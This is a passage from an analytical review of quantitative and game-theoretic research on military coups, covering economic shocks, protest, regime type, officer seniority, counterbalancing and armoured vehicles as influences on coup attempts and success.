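The multiplication also requires the probability of success given that someone tries, which Stata calls the conditional probability. By default, Stata instead reports a marginal probability, which estimates the chance that an attempt would succeed in an average country-year with the same measured conditions, including years when nobody would have tried. The two are equal only when ρ is zero, and they can be very different when attempts are rare. With a 3.3% chance of an attempt and a ρ of 0.5, a marginal probability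 of 0.69 would correspond to a conditional probability of about 0.97.

Powell does not specify whether the probabilities he reports are conditional or marginal. His figures of 0.69 and 0.36 lie on either side of the actual success rate of about one half, so they are probably close to the conditional probabilities. If they were marginal and ρ were strongly positive, far more than half of real attempts should have succeeded.

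### Later studies

Later researchers have also studied attempts and outcomes separately, but they disagree about counterbalancing. Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, used data from 1975 to 1999 and found a U-shaped effect on attempts. Dividing the military made attempts less likely until the country had about two equally strong organisations, and further division made them more likely. Böhmelt and Pilster expected the same pattern for success but did not find it.

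These results are nearly the opposite of those in Powell's dissertation, where counterbalancing affected success but had no clear effect on attempts. The U shape could explain part of the difference. Powell's model assumed that counterbalancing could only raise or only lower the risk of an attempt. If the risk first falls and then rises, the two effects can cancel out in such a model, leaving an estimate near zero. The U shape would not explain why Powell found an effect on success and Böhmelt and Pilster did not.

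Better measures of counterbalancing might settle the question. Sudduth notes complaints that *The Military Balance* classifies forces inconsistently, and De Bruin has since tested counterbalancing with new data on which forces are independent of the military command.

Separating attempts from success has also clarified the effect of civil war. Sudduth describes a 2015 study with Bell, based on global data from 1950 to 2011, which found that an ongoing civil war made coup attempts more likely but less likely to succeed. They argue that war makes the status quo worse for soldiers, especially when strong rebels threaten the government's survival, so more soldiers are willing to attempt a coup despite poor odds. A study of successful coups alone might have found no effect, because the increase in attempts could be offset by the lower success rate.

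Zhu's *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* (2024) returned to the selection model, with two probit equations and data from 1950 to 2023. The main predictor was regime type. There were about 17 attempts per 100 country-years under military regimes, 8 under personalist dictatorships, 3 under dominant parties and 2 in democracies. Success rates varied far less, from 44% under personalist dictators to 56% in monarchies. In the model, military and personalist regimes had significantly more attempts than dominant-party regimes. Few variables predicted success, but higher income was associated with a lower chance of it.

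Zhu takes the similar success rates as support for the view that plotters choose their moments carefully. Zhu assumes that plotters would gain about as much from winning as they would lose from failing, and so sets their minimum acceptable chance of success at 50%. Careful plotters would make success rates more alike. A dominant-party regime might be very hard to overthrow and still fall in half of the attempts against it, because only officers with unusual advantages try. But the rates would also be similar if regime type had little effect on plotters' chances.

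The estimate of ρ is too imprecise to distinguish between these explanations. It was 0.709, with a p-value of 0.445, so an estimate at least that far from zero would be common even if the true correlation were zero. Zhu takes this as a sign that selection bias may be weaker than expected. A more cautious reading is that the data are compatible with a strong correlation or with none.

Zhu's separation of the two equations is also weak. It relies on the number of previous coups, which Zhu includes only in the attempt equation, assuming that past coups do not affect whether a new one succeeds. But officers and rulers may both learn from earlier coups in ways that affect success. The variable also had little effect on attempts in Zhu's results, so it can do little to separate the two equations.

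## Economic crisis, weak legitimacy and protest as sources of disposition

Economic crises, unpopular governments and mass protests can all make officers more willing to attempt a coup. In the expected-value calculation, they mostly lower S, the value of the status quo. That lowers the threshold, so an officer will accept worse odds of success.

A recession leaves a ruler with less to give supporters. Krishnarajan's *Economic Growth and Coup Attempts*, an early draft, describes how rulers keep powerful supporters loyal with money, access to markets and influence over policy. When the economy shrinks, these supporters' businesses lose money and the government may cut the military budget, so they start to wonder whether another leader would treat them better. *When to Expect a Coup D'État?* (Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt, 2016) recounts a similar argument that International Monetary Fund programmes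 raise the risk of a coup because their loan conditions limit what a government can give the elite.

Soldiers may also have complaints of their own, since a government that runs short of money may pay them late or let their equipment decay. Powell gives examples of rulers who took care to avoid this. Kenneth Kaunda of Zambia tried to supply his soldiers with subsidised beer, and the rulers of the Ivory Coast gave theirs state jobs and other favours. The Ivory Coast had no coup for three decades, until 1999. Other grievances have little to do with money. The 2008 coup in Mauritania, for example, followed the dismissal of the heads of all the armed services.

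Officers may also think that the public will accept a takeover if the government has lost legitimacy, meaning the public's belief that it has a right to rule. In 2010 soldiers in Niger overthrew President Mamadou Tandja after he abolished presidential term limits. But as with Honduras in 2009, neighbouring countries had made the same change without a coup.

Protests can force officers to make a decision they would rather avoid. Gläßel, González and Scharpf (2020), in *Grist to the mill of subversion*, describe how this happens when a ruler orders soldiers to put down a peaceful crowd. Ordinary soldiers lack the training and equipment for this, and some may sympathise with the protesters. Their officers have to worry that their troops will disobey or desert, which could break up the army. The officers must either obey the order or refuse it, and removing the ruler may look safer than either.

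### Whether recessions lead to coups

*Citizens, Autocrats, and Plotters* (Galetovic and Sanhueza 2000) presents a model in which people cannot see an autocrat's policies but can see how the economy is doing. The threat of a coup gives the autocrat a reason to govern well, and coups become more likely in recessions. When the model was tested on 89 non-communist autocracies, a recession in the previous year raised the probability of a coup attempt by an average of 47% in relative terms. About 4.6% of country-years in Powell's data had an attempt, so an increase of that size would bring the figure to about 6.8%.

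They found that the level of income had only a weak effect, which fits their model's ambiguous prediction. Officers in a richer country may live better, but the state they could seize is also worth more.

Other researchers disagree about whether economic growth affects coups. Krishnarajan lists several older studies that linked downturns to coups, including a 1967 study of Latin America, and several from after 2010 that found no link. Clayton Thyne, who also found no link in Latin America, suggested that growth mostly affects the general population, whereas members of the elite carry out coups. Krishnarajan warns that most of the newer studies included growth only as a control variable, so other variables in the model could have absorbed its effect. Powell checked for this by leaving out variables such as regime type and social unrest, and growth still had no clear effect.

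Kim (2016), in *Revisiting Economic Shocks and Coups*, argues that researchers might miss a real effect of economic growth on coup attempts partly because gross domestic product (GDP) figures are unreliable in poor countries, where most attempts occur. Kim compared four widely used datasets and found that their growth rates were only loosely correlated (0.49 to 0.78) and that the estimated effect of growth on coup attempts varied with the dataset.

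The other reason is that temporary and lasting downturns may have different effects. Kim argues that any downturn improves a plotter's chances, but a lasting one also makes power less valuable. A similar point applies to disposition. The officer in the earlier example had a threshold of 0.8. One bad harvest that lowers the value of the status quo from 4 to 1 reduces the threshold to 0.7. If the slump is permanent and also cuts the value of winning from 10 to 6, the threshold is 0.81, close to its original level.

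Kim used changes in rainfall and temperature to isolate temporary downturns. Drought and heat reduce growth, but coup plots don't affect the weather, so any link between weather-driven growth and coups should not result from political trouble hurting the economy. A fall of 6 to 8 percentage points in weather-driven growth raised the probability of a coup attempt by about 9 to 11 percentage points, compared with only 0.08 to 0.6 points for the same fall in ordinary growth figures. Lasting changes in income, which Kim captured using oil prices, had little effect on coup attempts.

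Krishnarajan instead proposes that the effect of growth depends on the period. In data on 147 countries from 1962 to 2005, slow growth predicted coup attempts after the Cold War, but during it only in more democratic countries. Krishnarajan attributes this to American and Soviet support for friendly governments, whatever the state of their economies. This is plausible, but it conflicts with Galetovic and Sanhueza's result, because they studied only autocracies and most of their data probably came from the Cold War, given that their article appeared in 2000.

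### Testing 66 explanations

These disagreements partly reflect researchers' freedom to choose control variables. Gassebner and colleagues reviewed 42 statistical studies of coups and found that even the most common variable, income per person, appeared in fewer than 80% of them. A researcher who favours one explanation can easily find a set of controls that supports it.

They therefore used extreme bounds analysis, which tests each explanation with many different sets of controls. Their monthly data covered 164 countries from 1952 to 2011 and included 465 coup attempts. Every regression contained seven basic variables: income, growth in the previous year, democracy, whether the country had ever had a coup, and three terms for the time since the last one. They tested each of the other 59 factors by adding it to these seven, along with every combination of up to three of the remaining factors.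 This took more than three million regressions. They called a factor robust if, on average, more than 90% of the estimated distribution of its coefficient lay on the same side of zero.

One set of regressions includes controls for each region, and the other compares each country only with itself over time. The table gives the share of regressions in which selected factors were statistically significant at the 5% level.

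| Factor | Coup attempts | With regional controls | Within countries over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster growth in the previous year | Fewer | 79% | 69% |
| Government crises | More | 98% | 97% |
| Purges | More | 76% | 83% |
| State repression | More | 82% | 83% |
| General strikes | More | 64% | Not robust |
| Riots | More | Not robust | 74% |
| Secure property rights | Fewer | 68% | 83% |
| Higher income | No robust link | 22% | 38% |
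| Democracy | No robust link | 1% | 20% |

Economic growth passed both tests. Income and democracy failed both, as did every characteristic of the military, including spending per soldier and the number of separate forces. Having many democratic neighbours was associated with fewer attempts, as was faster population growth. The population result surprised Gassebner and colleagues because an earlier study of Africa had found the opposite. Civil war, a small population and a long-lasting regime predicted more attempts only in the comparison within countries.

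The result for property rights fits the expected-value calculation. Where the law does not protect property, whoever controls the state can take more of it, so a successful coup is worth more. Business owners may also support removing a government that threatens their property.

The result for repression is harder to explain. A harsher government should punish failed plotters more severely, which lowers F and raises the threshold, yet repressive governments faced more attempts. Gassebner and colleagues suggest that some elites knowingly accept a higher risk of coup attempts because repression costs them less than buying loyalty. Rulers may also repress more when they already feel threatened.

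The results for purges have a similar problem. Gassebner and colleagues used the previous year's growth, but they list purges and government crises without a lag. Rulers often purge the army after a failed coup, so some of these purges may have followed the attempts they appear to predict, and trying millions of sets of controls does not solve this.

A factor that fails the test may still be relevant, as Gassebner and colleagues caution. The test was especially hard for income because every regression held the country's coup history constant. If poverty helped cause the earlier coups, controlling for them hides part of its effect.

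The next table shows the main estimates for growth on roughly the same scale. The figure for Galetovic and Sanhueza applies their 47% estimate to the 4.6% of country-years with an attempt in Powell's data. The figure for Gassebner and colleagues is their average monthly effect multiplied by twelve.

| Estimate | Economic change | Rise in the yearly probability of an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Kim, ordinary growth figures | Growth falls by 6 to 8 points | 0.08 to 0.6 points |
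| Gassebner and colleagues | Growth falls by 7 points | About 1.2 points |
| Galetovic and Sanhueza | Recession in the previous year | About 2.2 points |
| Kim, weather-driven growth | Growth falls by 6 to 8 points | 9 to 11 points |

Kim's weather-based estimate implies that the risk roughly triples in an average country, and it is at least fifteen times as large as the estimates from ordinary growth figures. Poor GDP data can explain only a little of this gap. If the errors in the four datasets are independent, a correlation of 0.49 means that these errors cut the estimated effect by about half. Temporary downturns may be especially dangerous, as Kim argues, but the weather may also affect coups in ways that do not depend on growth. For example, a drought can raise food prices and set off protests in cities. The evidence favours a real but modest effect of recessions.

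### Military pay as a rival cause or a channel

Income had no clear effect on coup attempts in Powell's main model, but it became significant when he left out military spending per soldier. In that version, moving a country from the 80th to the 20th percentile of income raised the probability of an attempt from 0.022 to 0.035. Growth was insignificant in all seven versions of the model, so military spending cannot explain the disagreement about recessions.

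Powell concluded that earlier researchers who found an effect of income, such as Londregan and Poole, may have been misled because they left out military spending. He also concluded that wealth matters only because it gives governments the means to coup-proof. These conclusions do not fit together well. If rich governments have fewer coups because they can afford to keep soldiers content, then income works through spending. Holding spending constant means comparing rich and poor countries that spend the same on each soldier, which removes the rich countries' advantage. Researchers who left spending out would then have estimated the full effect of income correctly.

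Leaving out military spending would be a mistake if it affected coup attempts independently of income. For example, if governments that spend more per soldier because of foreign threats also happen to be richer, the estimated effect of income would include the effect of military spending.

Military spending is probably at least partly a channel, because wages are higher in richer countries and armies have to compete with civilian employers. But rulers also have some choice over spending, and one who fears a coup, as Mobutu did, may spend more. Successful coups also tend to raise military spending, so causation can run from coups to spending. Powell's measure covers equipment and training as well as pay, so it is a poor indicator of whether soldiers received their wages.

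Powell's estimate for income also changed less than its loss of significance suggests. Adding military spending reduced the coefficient from −0.075 to −0.043, so more than half of it remained. Its standard error rose from 0.032 to 0.042, and it was no longer statistically significant. The sample also shrank, from 5,426 country-years to 5,002. These results are compatible both with income having no effect of its own and with an effect as large as the one Powell found without military spending.

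### Regime type and legitimacy

Legitimacy is hard to measure, so researchers often use regime type as a proxy. Elections should make a coup harder to justify, because people can vote out a bad government. If this were the whole explanation, coup risk would fall steadily as countries became more democratic.

Powell instead estimates that coup attempts are most likely in regimes midway between autocracy and democracy. On the Polity scale, which runs from −10 (full autocracy) to +10 (full democracy), the estimated yearly probability of an attempt is 0.058 at the midpoint, 0.034 at −6 or +6, and 0.011 at either extreme.

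LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup?* suggests that full democracies are protected by electoral legitimacy and by the sanctions that often follow a coup against them, while full autocracies rely on repression and patronage. In the expected-value calculation, elections, the threat of sanctions and patronage all reduce officers' disposition to attempt a coup. Surveillance and repression make failure more dangerous, and also make a plot harder to organise. Regimes in between may hold rigged elections, which leaves them with neither a democracy's legitimacy nor an autocracy's full control.

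Gassebner and colleagues found no robust effect of democracy, but this does not necessarily contradict Powell. They divided countries into democracies and autocracies. If coup risk is highest midway between full autocracy and full democracy and falls equally toward each, both groups will contain some very safe countries and some dangerous ones, and their average risks may be almost the same.

Their measure does have the advantage of precise timing. In April 1987, an election in Fiji replaced a government led by indigenous politicians, and coups followed in May and October. Yearly data can easily assign such a coup to the wrong government. To avoid this, Gassebner and colleagues recoded the regime type for every year with a coup.

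Regime type is still an indirect measure of what the public thinks. Naunihal Singh argues that coups depend on coordination within the military, so public opinion has no effect on them. As evidence, he points out that economic growth, which should make a government more popular, was unrelated to coups. Kim's results weaken that argument, although a recession could also cause a coup by hurting officers directly.

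In *Naval Forces and Civil-Military Relations*, Böhmelt, Pilster and Tago think Singh overstates his case. They quote the Brazilian general Golbery do Couto e Silva, who took part in several coup attempts in the 1960s. He said committed plotters are always a minority in the army and "need public opinion to help convince the military itself". In this account, a government's unpopularity matters most for its effect on the many officers who are not plotting but might go along with a coup.

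Böhmelt and colleagues also offer some indirect evidence that civilian discontent reaches officers. Navies tend to recruit from the urban middle class and be based near cities, so naval officers may be more likely to share that class's political demands. Across all states from 1970 to 2007, they found more coup attempts in countries whose navies were larger relative to their armies. This is only a correlation, and countries with large navies may differ from others in many ways.

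### How protest affects disposition

Protest shows officers more directly that a government is unpopular. Johnson and Thyne (2018), in *Squeaky Wheels and Troop Loyalty*, argue that protest makes a coup more attractive by signalling that the government is illegitimate. The new rulers can then expect a better reception at home, and foreign governments are less likely to punish them. This raises W, the value of winning, in the expected-value calculation.

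They expected peaceful protests and protests near the capital to matter most. According to *How Domestic Protests Influence Coups*, Peace Science Digest's summary of their article, they studied 403 coup attempts in 150 countries between 1951 and 2005. Protests near the capital raised the likelihood of an attempt by nearly 250%, while protests elsewhere raised it only slightly. Nonviolent protests raised it by nearly 75% and violent ones by 13%. If a country's risk in a given month were 4 in 1,000, a protest near the capital would raise it to about 14, a nonviolent protest to about 7, and a violent one to about 4.5.

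It is difficult to know how much of this the protests caused. People may protest because they expect a coup, or a weak government may provoke both the protests and the coup attempt. Gerling (2017), in *Riots and the Window of Opportunity for Coup Plotters*, tried to solve this problem with data on 39 countries in sub-Saharan Africa from 1990 to 2007. Drought raises food prices, which hurts people in cities and makes them more likely to protest. Gerling used drought to isolate protests that coup plotters could not have caused. These protests raised the probability of an attempt by 5.49 percentage points, which doubled the average risk in drought years.

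This estimate is valid only if drought affects coups through urban protest alone. But drought also shrinks the economy and the government's revenue, which could leave soldiers unpaid. Kim found that only part of growth's effect on coup attempts works through protest. Gerling's estimate of protest's effect therefore probably includes some of the effect that drought has on coups in other ways.

Soldiers sometimes attempt a coup to stop protests rather than out of sympathy with the protesters. Gläßel and colleagues studied countries whose armies were fighting insurgents, where officers often suspect that the enemy is behind peaceful protests. Officers take strikes and demonstrations as signs that the insurgents are winning over the public and that the government is failing to contain them, which makes the officers more willing to seize power. Riots and guerrilla attacks have less effect, because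 officers tend to see them as the acts of a weakened enemy.

Plotters who fear that other officers will oppose them need allies. Strikes can provide these because they cost business owners money, which may persuade the owners to support a government that will end the walkouts. Demonstrations do much less damage to profits. Gläßel and colleagues expected strikes, but not demonstrations, to lead to coup attempts because only strikes raise both disposition and ability.

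In data on counterinsurgencies around the world from 1950 to 2005, strikes raised the risk of a coup, but demonstrations, riots and guerrilla attacks did not. In Argentina, strikes brought officers and business leaders together before the coup of 1976. In Venezuela in the mid-1960s, the insurgents failed to mobilise workers, business owners did not turn to the army, and officers did not attempt a coup despite considerable protest.

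Officers may also turn against a ruler to protect themselves. Gerling describes models in which elites remove an unpopular ruler because they fear that a revolution would remove them too. The coup may look like a concession to the protesters even though it is meant to keep most of the regime in place. In Egypt in 2013, for example, some observers thought the army had overthrown President Morsi to end a national crisis, while others thought the old elite was using the crisis to regain power.

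### How protest helps officers coordinate

Protest can also raise the chance that a coup succeeds. Suppose three commanders each believe the president should go, but none dares to say so. Each stays loyal because the other two might. A large protest in the capital shows them that the government is unpopular, and each knows that the other two have seen it.

Casper and Tyson developed this idea in *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat* (2014). In their model, members of the elite "overreact" to a protest, giving it more weight than what it reveals about the government alone would justify, because they know that everyone else has seen it too. Casper and Tyson expected protest to be a better signal in countries with a free press, and Gerling reports that they found a stronger link between protests and coups there.

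Gerling also reports that Powell, in his published article, found popular revolts made coup attempts more likely to succeed. If protest affected only disposition, it would bring in plotters who accept worse odds, and the success rate should fall. The higher success rate suggests that protest also helps plotters succeed.

Small changes in disposition and ability can together lead to a coup attempt. The officer with a threshold of 0.8 who puts the chance of success at 0.75 does not attempt a coup. If a protest lowers the value of the status quo from 4 to 3, the threshold falls to about 0.77. If the protest also raises the chance of success to 0.78, the officer attempts a coup, although neither change would be enough by itself.

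*The Extent of Military Involvement in Nonviolent, Civilian Revolts and Their Aftermath* covers 36 nonviolent revolts since 1945 that brought down a regime, and concludes that most could succeed only because the military allowed it. Because the study includes only successful revolts, it cannot show how often soldiers remain loyal and the protest fails.

Protest can also work against plotters. *Media Freedom in the Shadow of a Coup* presents a model in which well-informed citizens may protest against a ruler, but also to restore him after a palace coup. When the presidential guard attempted a coup in Burkina Faso in September 2015, protests against it made clear that the guard did not control most of the country. Four days later, the leaders of the regular army announced that their troops were marching on the capital to restore President Michel Kafando.

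## What gives plotters the ability to succeed

The presidential guard's attempt in Burkina Faso failed after the regular army opposed it. Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that the outcome of most attempts depends on what soldiers expect other soldiers to do. An officer who learns that a coup has begun must choose a side before he knows which will win, and he can lose his career or his life if he chooses wrong. He may also fear starting a civil war. He therefore joins the side he expects the others to join, even if he would rather it lost.

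Singh thinks a side wins a coup by making its victory look certain, which he calls "making a fact". If he is right, the number of troops behind a plot is a poor guide to its chances. He rejects two older views, which Orbach (2017) describes in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*. One, associated with Luttwak, treats a coup as a battle won by the stronger and more skilful side. The other treats it as a violent election within the elite, won by the more popular side.

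### A game with two units

Suppose a coup has begun and only two army units can affect the outcome. Each commander must back the coup or the government without knowing what the other will do. One wants the coup to succeed and the other wants the government to survive, but both dread a fight between their units. The values below are invented for illustration.

| Outcome | Value to the commander who favours the coup | Value to the commander who favours the government |
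|---|---|---|
| Both back the coup | 10 | 4 |
| Both back the government | 4 | 10 |
| They split and fight | −20 | −20 |

If both commanders expect the coup to win, both back it, and if both expect the government to survive, both back the government. In either case, neither would gain by being the only one to switch sides. Their preferences alone do not determine which outcome occurs.

Let q be the probability a commander assigns to the other unit backing the coup. The commander who favours the coup has an expected payoff of 10q − 20(1 − q) from backing it and 4(1 − q) − 20q from backing the government, so he backs the coup if q is above 24/54, or about 0.44. The commander who favours the government backs the coup if q is above 30/54, or about 0.56.

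The commanders' preferences affect their choices only when q lies between 0.44 and 0.56. At a q of 0.6, even the commander who wants the coup to fail will join it, and at 0.4 even the one who wants it to succeed will oppose it.

That range is narrow because fighting is so harmful to both commanders. If a split were worth 0 to each instead of −20, the thresholds would be 0.29 and 0.71, and preferences would matter much more. In *Seizing Power*, a review of the book, Sutton (2016) points out that Singh's theory rests on this assumption, since both sides must care more about avoiding bloodshed within the army than about their own political aims.

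Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, analyse a similar game with many potential participants. Each has slightly different information about how large a share of them must join to bring down the government. Joining a successful coup brings a gain of b, and joining a failed one brings a loss of 1. When their information is nearly perfect, everyone joins if the required share is below b/(1 + b), and nobody joins if it is higher. The coup therefore succeeds when up to half of them are needed if the gain equals the loss, and when up to three-quarters are needed if the gain is three times the loss.

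In this model, greater disposition also makes a coup more likely to succeed, because each participant knows that the others have more to gain and so expects more of them to join. The disposition of the army as a whole is therefore part of each plotter's ability.

Baker and colleagues also compared outcomes by breadth of participation, using the Cline Center's data from 1950 to 2021. Of 82 coups with broad popular involvement, 71 succeeded, while none of the 198 classed as conspiracies did. The second figure is not very informative, because the Cline Center uses "conspiracy" for plots that never became attempts. Broad support may be partly a result of success, since people join a coup that seems to be winning.

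### Singh's evidence

Singh spent 300 hours interviewing participants in ten coup attempts in Ghana and analysed attempts worldwide from 1950 to 2000. Orbach reports that most of the officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose. They backed the likely winner out of self-interest and a sense of responsibility for their soldiers.

It is hard to know how far to trust these accounts. In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh describes officers who convincingly explained their coup as a response to an elected leader's abuses. He later found that they had started plotting, or at least considering a coup, years earlier. He concluded that he could not establish people's motives even after interviewing each person for about six hours and talking to others who knew them. Officers' explanations of why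 they chose a side raise the same problem, because wanting to avoid bloodshed is a more flattering reason than wanting a promotion.

The Soviet coup of August 1991 is better evidence against the view that coups are battles. The plotters included the senior military leadership and had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. But Yeltsin's side persuaded the army and the public that the plotters had little support and that soldiers were deserting them. The plotters became almost certain that their own troops would disobey, and they called off an attack on the parliament.

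Other cases fit less well. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, Beth Rabinowitz questions Singh's account of a 1967 attempt in Ghana. Singh argues that it nearly succeeded because the plotters controlled information and confused senior officers. But it collapsed when loyal mid-ranking officers arrested the plotters, which suggests to Rabinowitz that loyalty mattered more than messaging. In Turkey in 2016, plotters seized a major television station and still failed. President Erdoğan reached the public through a mobile phone, crowds surrounded the tanks, and the main opposition parties condemned the coup.

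Orbach also objects that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and that Singh dismisses ideology and civilian authority too quickly. In the German plot of July 1944, both sides assumed that soldiers would not follow the conspirators while Hitler was alive. Once officers learned that he had survived, the conspirators could no longer credibly claim to have the army behind them. In the Japanese revolt of February 1936, the army's leaders were divided until the emperor intervened.

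These two cases improve Singh's theory more than they refute it. Ideology and the emperor's authority mattered partly because every officer knew how they would affect the others. To predict an outcome, researchers therefore need to know both the military facts and what the officers believe about one another, which they can rarely measure before a coup. Anderson (2016), in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, likewise argues that bloodless coups in countries used to them need a different analysis from a coup that breaks with a country's traditions, such as Pinochet's in Chile.

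Singh's statistical evidence is weaker than the interview evidence. Sutton points out that it relies on two patterns: attempts succeed more often when senior officers lead them and when earlier coups in the same country succeeded.

### Why senior officers succeed more often

Success rates vary greatly with the seniority of the coup's leader. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) identifies the leaders of 477 military coup attempts from 1950 to 2017. Elite officers succeeded in 76.4% of their attempts, compared with 29% for combat officers. Elite officers led 40% of all the attempts but about 64% of the successful ones.

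Albrecht and colleagues use "elite officer" for someone who already belongs to the political leadership, such as a defence minister, a chief of staff or a member of a ruling junta. All other officers are combat officers. The distinction usually matches rank, but 49 of the combat officer coups included a general. Egypt's 1952 coup, for example, counts as a combat officer coup even though a general took part, because Colonel Nasser led it as a political outsider. By 1954 he was a member of the junta, so his coup that year counts as an elite officer coup.

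Singh attributes the success of senior officers to their credibility. When a chief of staff claims that the army supports a coup, other commanders have good reason to believe him, because he has the authority and contacts to have arranged that support. In the two-unit game, the chief of staff starts with a high q. A captain who makes the same claim must overcome the suspicion that he speaks only for his own company.

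Sutton suggests that senior officers may command more force, since a general can give orders to several colonels at once. If only direct command of the fighting units mattered, colonels and majors should do at least as well as generals, because they are the ones who have it. Rank brings both credibility and troops, and the success rates cannot show which matters more.

Elite officers may also face less resistance because they usually want to remove a rival and keep most of the regime, while combat officers are more likely to threaten everyone at the top. A minister who expects to keep his post under the new ruler has little reason to defend the old one.

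Part of the gap could come from disposition. Capozza (2026) argues in *When Coups Win* that plotters act as soon as their prospects justify the risk, so success rates reflect the risks and rewards they face rather than the strength of the government. Elite officers have comfortable positions to lose and should wait for good odds. If winning is worth 10 and failing −20, as in the earlier example, an officer whose status quo is worth 3 would hold out for about a 77% chance of success. An officer would accept a 29% chance only if the status quo were worth about −11 or less. Some combat officers may be that desperate, but others probably overrate their chances.

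Different measures seem to prevent coups by elite officers and by combat officers. Using data on coups, public spending and officers' salaries in the Middle East and North Africa, Albrecht and Eibl (2018) found that counterbalancing and devoting a larger share of spending to defence were more effective at preventing coups by elite officers. Higher social spending reduced the risk from combat officers. One possible reason is that combat officers live more like the rest of the population and share more of its grievances.

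Political liberalisation made combat officers less likely to attempt coups and elite officers more likely to do so. Elite officers have more to lose when a regime opens up. Albrecht and colleagues cite the military takeovers in Myanmar in 1988 and 2021 as attempts to prevent such losses.

A ruler who cares only about surviving should worry more about elite officers than combat officers, even though elite officers make fewer attempts. At the average success rates, preventing ten attempts by elite officers would avert seven or eight successful coups, compared with about three for ten attempts by combat officers. But the results on prevention come from one region, so they may not apply to sub-Saharan Africa, where combat officers led nearly two-thirds of attempts.

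### How rival forces defeat coups

Counterbalancing could make coups fail either because plotters find it harder to coordinate with forces outside the army's chain of command or because members of those forces choose to fight the coup. In *Preventing Coups d'état*, De Bruin (2018) tested these explanations with new data on security forces in many countries and case studies of 16 coup attempts. De Bruin found that counterbalancing made attempts less likely to succeed, mainly because it gave some soldiers a reason to resist.

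De Bruin developed the research into a book, *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020). De Bruin (2021) explains in *6+1 Questions* that its data cover 110 countries over fifty years and draw on more than 2,200 sources, including documents, memoirs and news stories. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, 12 of the 16 attempts failed, and resistance was much more prominent in the attempts than coordination problems.

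Members of a rival force have reason to resist because they cannot trust the plotters to keep them on. A new ruler may see a presidential guard as a threat and disband it, whatever the plotters promised. In the two-unit game, suppose the commander who favours the government leads such a guard, and a successful coup is worth −10 to him instead of 4. He now joins only if he thinks the chance that the other unit will join is above 0.75, up from 0.56. If he expects a successful coup to be as bad for him as losing a battle (−20), he never joins, however certain he is that the coup will succeed.

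De Bruin's explanation therefore limits when Singh's applies. Officers join the side they expect other officers to join when they can accept either outcome, but counterbalancing creates a group that finds one outcome unacceptable. De Bruin also found that coup attempts were more likely to escalate into civil war when the ruler had an armed counterweight.

Counterbalancing did not reduce the number of coup attempts, and creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year. This matches Powell's dissertation but not his published article, which linked a larger paramilitary share to fewer attempts.

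Plotters who weigh their odds may still attempt a coup when those odds worsen. De Bruin told Hamilton College that counterbalancing can provoke attempts by causing resentment within the armed forces. For example, an officer might have a threshold of 0.8, meaning he will attempt a coup only if his chance of success is at least that high, and put his chance at 0.85. The ruler creates a rival force, which cuts that chance to 0.70. The officer sees the new force as an insult and a threat to the army's budget, so the value of the status quo falls from 4 to 0 and his threshold drops to 0.67. He still attempts a coup because 0.70 is above his new threshold, although he is now more likely to fail.

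The effect of a new security force may depend on its type. New militias and intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. De Bruin also found that Sierra Leone and Cuba, which created paramilitary police, avoided the backlash seen in Ghana, which created a presidential guard, and Mali, which created a militia. Ghana's case suggests that a guard can also provoke soldiers, even though guards had no significant effect on average.

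De Bruin acknowledges that rulers who already fear a coup may be more likely to create a new force. This would make counterbalancing look more provocative than it is, and could hide a real deterrent effect. For the same reason, De Bruin probably underestimates how much counterbalancing reduces coup success. If vulnerable rulers are more likely to counterbalance, coups against them should succeed more often, yet De Bruin found that they succeeded less often.

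A result from Baker and colleagues may show this problem. In their model, governments with more coup-proofing were weaker, and they suggest that coup-proofing may be a symptom of vulnerability. Their measure of coup-proofing also had almost the same average in country-years with failed coups (1.67) and successful ones (1.72). Gutmann, who worked on the test of 66 explanations, wanted De Bruin to show how the results on success change with different measures of counterbalancing. That comparison would be valuable because the findings have changed so often from one study to the next.

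### Armoured vehicles

In *How Mechanization Shapes Coups*, Choulis, Mehrl and colleagues (2022) found that armies with more armoured vehicles per 100 ground combat soldiers were less of a coup threat to their governments. The data cover 6,153 country-years from 1979 to 2019, of which 155 had at least one coup attempt.

An army with no armoured vehicles had an estimated 3.5% chance of attempting a coup in a given year. The chance was 1.8% at the 75th percentile, or about three vehicles per 100 soldiers, and about 0.6% at the highest level in the data. These estimates come from a version of the model that covers 4,415 country-years and accounts for military spending, income, regime type and recent conflict. The uncertainty is considerable, and going from none to three vehicles per 100 soldiers could have reduced the odds of an attempt by anywhere from about 16% to 72%. A separate selection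 model showed no effect of armoured vehicles on whether attempts succeeded.

Choulis and colleagues consider three explanations, based on Singh's three views of coups. If coups are battles, armoured vehicles should help plotters and lead to more attempts, but the data do not show this. If coups are elections, new equipment may keep officers content. Huntington advised new democracies to give their soldiers "toys". If coups are coordination games, heavier weapons make a split in the army more destructive, so officers are more afraid of starting one. In Turkey in 2016, for example, armoured units fought each other in several places and both sides had many casualties.

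Choulis and colleagues favour the coordination explanation, but fear of a destructive fight can either deter a coup or help it. If a split in the two-unit game is worth −40 instead of −20, the commander who favours the coup becomes more cautious, and his threshold rises from 0.44 to 0.47. But the commander who favours the government becomes readier to give in, and his threshold falls from 0.56 to 0.53. Choulis and colleagues argue that the deterrent effect is stronger because plotters have to prepare in secret and cannot be sure who will join them. That is reasonable, but it is a claim about what plotters know, which the number of vehicles does not measure.

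The results also do not rule out contentment as an explanation. The effect remained when Choulis and colleagues controlled for spending per soldier, which they see as evidence against the "toys" explanation. But officers may value modern equipment for its prestige, or for the bribes that come with buying it, in ways that spending per soldier does not measure.

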